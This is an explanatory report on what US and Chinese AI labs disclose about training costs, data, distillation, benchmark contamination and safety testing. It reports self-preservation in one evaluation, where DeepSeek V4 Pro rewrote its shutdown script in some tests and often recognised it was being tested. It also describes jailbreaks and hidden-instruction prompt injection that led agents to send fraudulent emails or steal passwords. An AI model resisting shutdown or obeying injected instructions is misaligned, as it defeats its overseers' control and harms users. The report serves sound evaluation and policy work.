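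This is the cost of training R1 from the finished V3 model. Adding the cost of V3 brings the total to about $5.9 million, which still excludes the preparatory experiments, which DeepSeek ran on a smaller model and older chips.

The omitted costs can be large. IBM told the index team that its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model cost about $10 million, including only $2 million for the final pre-training run. Data processing cost twice as much as that run. The software company Writer reported almost the opposite split, with roughly $6 million for compute and $1.5 million for research and development, so no standard ratio can convert DeepSeek's figure into a full cost. *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2's report on its latest model family, avoids giving a single dollar figure for this reason. It describes testing four learning rates for one tuning stage, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. These tests used about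 37,000 GPU-hours, largely to choose one setting, which is seven times what DeepSeek reported for all of V3's final tuning.

### Two much larger numbers

SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion to buy, with a further $944 million to run them. It thought the company had access to around 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, shared with its parent hedge fund, High-Flyer. This doesn't prove that the $5.6 million figure was false, as some people claimed, because a company can own a billion dollars' worth of servers and use a small share of them for two months. The rest can be used for experiments, answering users' questions or trading shares, and all of them remain available for the next model. SemiAnalysis also relied on its own sources, and DeepSeek has not published an inventory that would confirm the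 estimate.

In the same month, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that DeepSeek did not "do for $6M what cost US AI companies billions", because Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. Sonnet was nine to twelve months older and, in Amodei's view, better. Amodei estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about fourfold each year, which would put V3's cost roughly on trend. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts the fall at about threefold a year and treats DeepSeek's innovations as part of that trend.

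| Figure | What it covers |
| --- | --- |
| $294,000 | Chip time to turn V3 into R1, at an assumed rent |
| $5.576 million | Chip time for V3's official training, at the same rent |
| "A few $10M's" | Training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no breakdown |
| About $1.6 billion | Buying all of DeepSeek's servers (an outside estimate) |

Amodei's argument is the more useful correction because it tries to compare like with like. However, he was also arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China, and he gave no GPU-hours, chip count or account of what the Sonnet figure included. Readers can recalculate DeepSeek's figure and dispute its assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, but they can't check Anthropic's figure this way.

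### What US labs disclose about compute

The leading US labs publish almost nothing on this point for their closed flagship models. Most of what the public knows comes from remarks such as Amodei's, or Sam Altman's 2023 statement that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in the 2024 index but gave no answer in 2025. Without published figures, Epoch AI can only presume that R1 cost a fraction of what OpenAI spent developing the rival model o1.

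Google gave the index team the fullest defence of withholding this information, arguing that exact compute figures, combined with a model's size and a summary of its data, could show competitors its approach and help attackers reverse-engineer the system. The competitive risk is believable, and DeepSeek accepted it when it published V3's size, token count and GPU-hours together. The security argument is as hard to believe as it was when OpenAI cited safety for withholding GPT-4's training compute. Anthropic offered only a sentence about protecting competitive advantages and intellectual property, which its entry repeats for 27 of the 100 questions.

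US companies disclose more when they release weights. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists 2.1 million H100 hours for OpenAI's gpt-oss, which would cost $4.2 million at the hourly price DeepSeek assumed. Meta reported 7.38 million H100 hours for its Llama 4 models but no longer gave the number of chips. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4.

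Chinese labs also differ in how much they disclose about compute. MiniMax reported that reinforcement learning for M1 took three weeks on 512 H800s and cost about $0.53 million. Alibaba's only compute point in the index was for using its own data centres, so readers of the Qwen3 report cannot do the calculation that DeepSeek's readers can do for V3. DeepSeek's openness about compute is largely its own practice and should not be credited to Chinese labs as a group.

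### Where the data came from

Neither group says much about its training data. DeepSeek disclosed that it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, with a larger share of mathematics and code than it used for the model's predecessor, but it did not give the proportions of each language or subject. It described the material as ordinary web pages and e-books. Elsewhere on its website, it mentions data licensed from other companies but doesn't name them. Stanford CRFM found an unanswered request on DeepSeek's public code site for the name of its web crawler, which site owners need to block it.

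In a 2024 paper on an image-reading model, DeepSeek named Anna's Archive, an online library of pirated books, as a source of training data. The V3 report names no source for books. Copyright gives both DeepSeek and US labs a reason not to name their sources. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit by authors. Wan and colleagues found that only IBM named the sources of its licensed data, and only IBM described its data well enough for outsiders to replicate it. They expect some improvement from the EU's AI Act, which requires developers who offer models in Europe to publish a summary of their training data, even if they haven't signed the EU's voluntary code.

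### Accusations of distillation

More specifically, US labs complain that some Chinese training data came from US models. OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models' answers to build competitors. Bloomberg reported that in late 2024 Microsoft's security researchers had noticed accounts they believed were linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service. OpenAI repeated the accusation in a memo to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party in February 2026. Neither of OpenAI's statements came with records that outsiders could examine.

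DeepSeek replied in the supplement to its Nature paper, quoted by Stanford CRFM, that V3's initial training used no synthetic data. It said that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 might have learned from them indirectly, but that it had not intentionally included such text in the last phase of that training. Indirect learning would explain why V3 sometimes introduced itself as ChatGPT, though so would deliberate copying. In DeepSeek's favour, OpenAI showed users only summaries of o1's reasoning, which left little for R1 to imitate directly. Readers cannot check DeepSeek's description of the training data because they cannot see the data.

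Anthropic's accusations were more detailed. In February 2026 it named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude:

| | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Main targets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grading answers for reinforcement learning |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer use |
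| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents |

Anthropic said it had identified the companies from IP addresses, account metadata and information from industry partners. It described one technique, in which the accounts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer, but it did not release the logs. It also used the findings to argue for chip export controls, which it already supported.

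If Anthropic's counts are right, distillation could have shaped MiniMax's models considerably, but it is a poor explanation for most of what DeepSeek achieved. DeepSeek tuned R1 on about 800,000 examples, so its 150,000 exchanges would be less than a fifth of a comparable set even if every one was usable, and negligible next to the trillions of tokens used in initial training. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would make up about sixteen such sets. DeepSeek's Nature reply came five months before these accusations and does not address them.

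Undisclosed distillation would also make a lab's other disclosures misleading. A lab that trained its model on Claude's answers would get some of the benefit of Anthropic's spending, but its own GPU-hour count would not reflect this. Researchers might also credit a new algorithm for abilities that came from distillation.

### When a model has seen the test

Research on Qwen2.5 shows how scientists can go wrong when they build on a model without knowing its training data. In the first half of 2025, several teams reported that Qwen models improved at mathematics with very weak or even nonsensical training signals. Shao, Li and colleagues found large gains from random rewards and a gain of about 24 points from rewarding wrong answers. They attributed much of the improvement to Qwen's tendency to write code as it reasons.

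*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorized problems from MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems. Given only the first 60% of each question, the model completed the missing text exactly in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the problems. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8% of the questions. On a set of problems published after Qwen2.5 came out, Qwen's completion rate fell to zero.

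The team then generated fresh arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. On these problems, correct rewards improved Qwen, but random or wrong rewards did not reliably help. This undermined the claim that models can learn to reason from meaningless feedback, at least where the evidence came from Qwen on old tests. The finding casts less doubt on the DAPO comparison in the previous section. That comparison also used a test from before Qwen2.5's release, AIME 2024, but both teams started from the same Qwen model, so memorised answers would not easily explain why one scored higher.

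None of this proves that Alibaba cheated. The MATH problems had been online since 2021, and Alibaba had described a filter for removing training examples that overlapped with tests, but the filter may have missed copies. Memorization and the coding habit could both have contributed.

US labs are no more open than Chinese labs about how much their training data overlaps with their tests, since none of the 13 companies in the index disclosed this. Researchers could check Qwen for overlap because they had its weights and could make it continue a half-finished test question as plain text. They don't have the weights of GPT-5 or Claude. They wouldn't need this experiment for Ai2's OLMo, because they could search its training data for the questions.

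## Safety tests and risk reporting

The system card for a new Claude or GPT model is often more than a hundred pages long. It reports whether the model could help make biological weapons, break into computers or deceive the people testing it. Many Chinese technical reports leave these subjects out. A lab that reports no result may still have run the test and kept the result private, and outsiders usually can't tell whether it did.

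### How rarely Chinese labs publish results

The research firm SemiAnalysis published the widest count of safety test reporting in October 2026. It reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 15, 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). SemiAnalysis counted a model as having safety results only if it could match a published result to that specific model.

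| | Releases | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Safety result at any time | 31 | 3.6% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The other 13 releases presumably came with some statement about safety but no result for the model itself. The count averages 95 releases per company, so it must include many minor variants, and a count of flagship models alone would be more useful. The figures show that Chinese labs very rarely publish a safety result, but not how far they differ from US labs, because SemiAnalysis did not count US releases in the same way.

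Chinese companies run some safety tests because the law requires it. Before offering a chatbot to the public, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks, most of them about the content of a model's answers, and requires acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of test questions. Companies must also promptly report illegal content or misuse to the authorities, so the regulator receives information that the public does not (Future of Life Institute, *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications*, 2025). Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that in July 2026 the authorities began building a state-led benchmark that covers data leaks and false answers.

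These rules are mainly about content, and a model can pass a content test and still be useful to someone planning a cyberattack. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) found that only three of seven companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had published substantial tests for dangerous capabilities of this kind. The other four were Meta and xAI from the US and DeepSeek and Z.ai from China.

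### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, has since published two more editions of its *AI Safety Index*. For the 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators.

| | Overall, July 2025 | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Risk assessment, July 2026 | Information sharing, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
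| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C | C | C+ | B- |
| Meta | D | D | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | F | D | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba | – | D- | D- | F | D |
| xAI | D | D | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F | F | D- |

(The text of the 2026 edition gives OpenAI a C+, while its table has a C.)

All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, where the reviewers found little or nothing to assess. Overall, the US company xAI scored below Z.ai and Alibaba, and the French company Mistral came last, so the index's scores do not split strictly by country. Only three US labs scored well above the Chinese ones.

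The Chinese grades would probably have been lower without China's regulations. The institute explained Chinese laws and standards to the reviewers so that they would not judge the companies only by Western habits of voluntary publication. Neither Z.ai nor Alibaba had published a safety framework, which sets out the risks that would make a developer delay or restrict a model, although Z.ai had promised one at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The institute therefore concluded that the two companies' ratings largely reflected the Chinese rules. The reviewers also criticised Chinese companies for leaving the most extreme risks to the government, which they called "complete passivity".

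The index is a rough guide to transparency. Its information-sharing grade depends partly on whether a company signed the EU's voluntary code, answered the institute's survey and endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence. A lab could decline all three and still publish every test it ran. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns. The index also uses evidence only up to June 3, 2026, before DeepSeek's most important changes.

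### Lapses in US reporting

US labs have sometimes released models with late, sparse or missing safety reports. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later, with little detail on dangerous capabilities. Meta's card for Llama 4, released that April, covered weapons and cyberattack tests in a few sentences without scores. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the same month without a system card, arguing that it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card in August.

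When a company does publish a card, it still controls the contents. OpenAI includes excerpts from outside testers' reports but has the final say over what goes in, according to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). According to the institute's 2026 index, OpenAI's outside tests finished only after many employees were already using the model, and no company had run human uplift trials on the flagship models the institute graded. These trials measure whether people do better at a dangerous task with the model's help.

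METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed one of these reports in October 2026. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. It called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Still, Anthropic had published a detailed argument that METR could criticise, which most Chinese labs have not done.

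California has required part of this reporting since January 2026. Its law, SB 53, applies most fully to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn over $500 million a year. DeepSeek's V3 took roughly a thirtieth of that number of operations to train. Developers that meet both criteria must publish a safety framework. With each new frontier model, they must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played. They must report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. Developers can redact trade secrets and security details. The law does not prescribe specific tests, so two companies can comply while publishing very different amounts of evidence.

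### DeepSeek's changes

DeepSeek's January 2025 report on R1 had almost nothing on safety. The version in Nature, revised after peer review, has a long safety supplement. DeepSeek tested R1 on public benchmarks, on 1,120 questions of its own, and with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat a model's safety training. It rated R1's own safety as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's, and said that guardrails, the filters a provider runs around a hosted model, made its online service much safer. People who download the weights do not get these filters.

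The supplement did not immediately change how DeepSeek released models. In December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reported that the company did not appear to have run any safety tests before releasing V3.2. DeepSeek may have tested the model privately, but it had already shown with the Nature paper that it could publish such results.

Almost a year later, DeepSeek paid Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, to test an updated V4 Pro. Concordia's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation and loss of control. It compares the model with its previous version, Z.ai's GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. Concordia designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. The two companies agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome, and DeepSeek could not review, revise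 or veto the findings. This arrangement is better than OpenAI's, which gives OpenAI the final say over its system cards.

Concordia found V4 Pro less dangerous than the strongest open and closed models in all five areas, and safer than its predecessor. The model could help people find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests and might help with laboratory troubleshooting.

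The model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when testers adapted their jailbreaks to its replies. Guardrails improved resistance to such attacks by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology. In tests of whether the model would let people turn it off, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. Concordia advised caution about that result because the model often identified the situation as a test.

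Concordia also tested the model only through an API, so its results do not show what someone could do by retraining the downloaded weights. The "0813" in the model's name suggests an August 13 version, so the report probably appeared about three months after the model. SemiAnalysis would count such a result as published, but not as available at launch.

DeepSeek published its first release policy on December 3, 2026, eight days after Concordia's report. None of the twelve developers with safety policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* was Chinese. DeepSeek's policy grades a model separately on cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, manipulation and loss of control:

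| Tier | Model's level in that risk area | Condition for releasing the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the usual safety evaluation |
| L2 | At or above that model but below the frontier | Add safeguards, compare the risk with set red lines and get approval from an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier models | Show a documented safety margin below the red lines and get the committee's approval |

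DeepSeek must test without guardrails every model it plans to release with open weights, according to 刘's *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026). This is the right test because many people will run the model that way. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can delay the release, use a different version or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

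The tiers depend on what other developers have already released. Each stronger open model raises the limit for L1, so a capability that needs special approval this year may need only the usual evaluation next year. DeepSeek has partly anticipated this problem by requiring its risk estimates to record both the risk a release adds and the cumulative risk, according to 程 (2026) in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. US policies have a related weakness. The 2026 index criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their promises to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do.

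DeepSeek promises to publish a model card with every release, including a summary of test results and its reasons for releasing the model, but a technical report only where appropriate. It records the safety margin for an L3 model internally, and *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) describes the policy as a public summary of an internal framework. The ethics committee has at least seven members, all from DeepSeek's teams, though it can invite outside experts. The policy takes its red lines from a framework that Concordia co-wrote, so a second check by an evaluator with no part in that framework would be useful. A day after the policy appeared, *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (观察者网, 2026) reported that the file was no longer on DeepSeek's website, but gave no reason.

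### Tests that need no permission

Outsiders can download DeepSeek's models and test their safety without waiting for DeepSeek to publish results. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, did this in September 2025. It ran three DeepSeek models on its own servers and compared them with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4.

CAISI tested whether instructions hidden in a task could make an AI agent send fraudulent emails or steal passwords in a simulated environment. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, followed such instructions twelve times as often as the US frontier models did. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. DeepSeek's models also repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the US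 models. CAISI ran the weights itself, so the bias must be in the model and not only in filters on DeepSeek's website.

CAISI is part of the US government, which wants American AI to win, and the Commerce Department presented the results as a warning against foreign AI. Some of the security gap may come from guardrails that US companies run around their hosted models, although gpt-oss is also open-weight. But anyone with enough hardware can repeat the tests on the same weights. In January 2025, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had already got R1 to answer all 50 harmful prompts they tried. More than a year later, Concordia's jailbreak tests, which DeepSeek paid for, also supported CAISI's security findings.

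The US and British governments have also tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's closed models before release, but only by agreement with the companies. Outsiders without such an agreement can send prompts to Claude or GPT but cannot remove the guardrails or examine the weights.

### The dispute over releasing weights

Safety researchers disagree about whether open weights make AI safer. Supporters say nobody can make a model safe without studying it, and that this work should not be left to the company selling it. Goodfire, a US start-up that studies how models work internally, published tools in April 2025 for identifying concepts inside R1, including one linked to backtracking in its reasoning. DeepSeek makes a similar argument in its policy, and adds that open models let users keep their data on their own machines and depend less on one provider.

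Opponents answer that a safety finding comes too late if the model is already on thousands of computers. Webster notes that anyone with enough computing power can use open weights for cyberattacks. *Red Lines* (2026), a report by the US think tank CNAS, calls Chinese AI systems a serious and growing threat to national security, partly because anyone in the world can download them.

In June 2026, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 matched models such as Claude Opus 4.8 on agent tasks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The same month, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its stronger model, Fable 5, days after its public release. The government could do that because Anthropic controlled access to the model. If someone had found a similar danger in GLM-5.2, neither Z.ai nor the Chinese government could have recalled the copies people had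 already downloaded.

Much of the dispute is about how much a new release adds to the models attackers already have. If a similar open model is available, another adds little danger and may still help researchers, but many small additions can together make attackers much more capable. The lag between closed and open models also matters, because developers can use that time to find and fix software flaws before the capability to exploit them becomes freely available. The case for releasing weights without restriction weakens as that lag shrinks.

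Chinese safety researchers make some of the same criticisms. Concordia warns that a less capable model can still be risky to deploy if its safeguards are easy to defeat, especially when people run it without guardrails. Zhou Bowen, who directs the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, and colleagues argued in 2024 that safety should advance as fast as capability but was lagging behind. The laboratory publishes the kind of risk assessment that most Chinese companies do not. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026), its latest, broadly analyzes frontier risks. Zeng Yi, founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, was one of seven reviewers for the 2026 index that failed DeepSeek, though reviewers' individual grades are confidential.

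Safeguards that stay with the weights would answer part of the objection. Researchers at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute tested one in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by removing texts about dangerous biology from a model's training data. The model remained poor at the subject even after they retrained it on about 300 million tokens of such material. It could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so the method does not stop an attacker who already has the right documents. The method is harder to apply to cyberattacks, because exploiting a flaw and fixing it require much of the same knowledge. 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent now plan to reduce the cyberattack capabilities of their advanced models. If they publish test results from before and after the change, outsiders can download the weights and check whether it worked.
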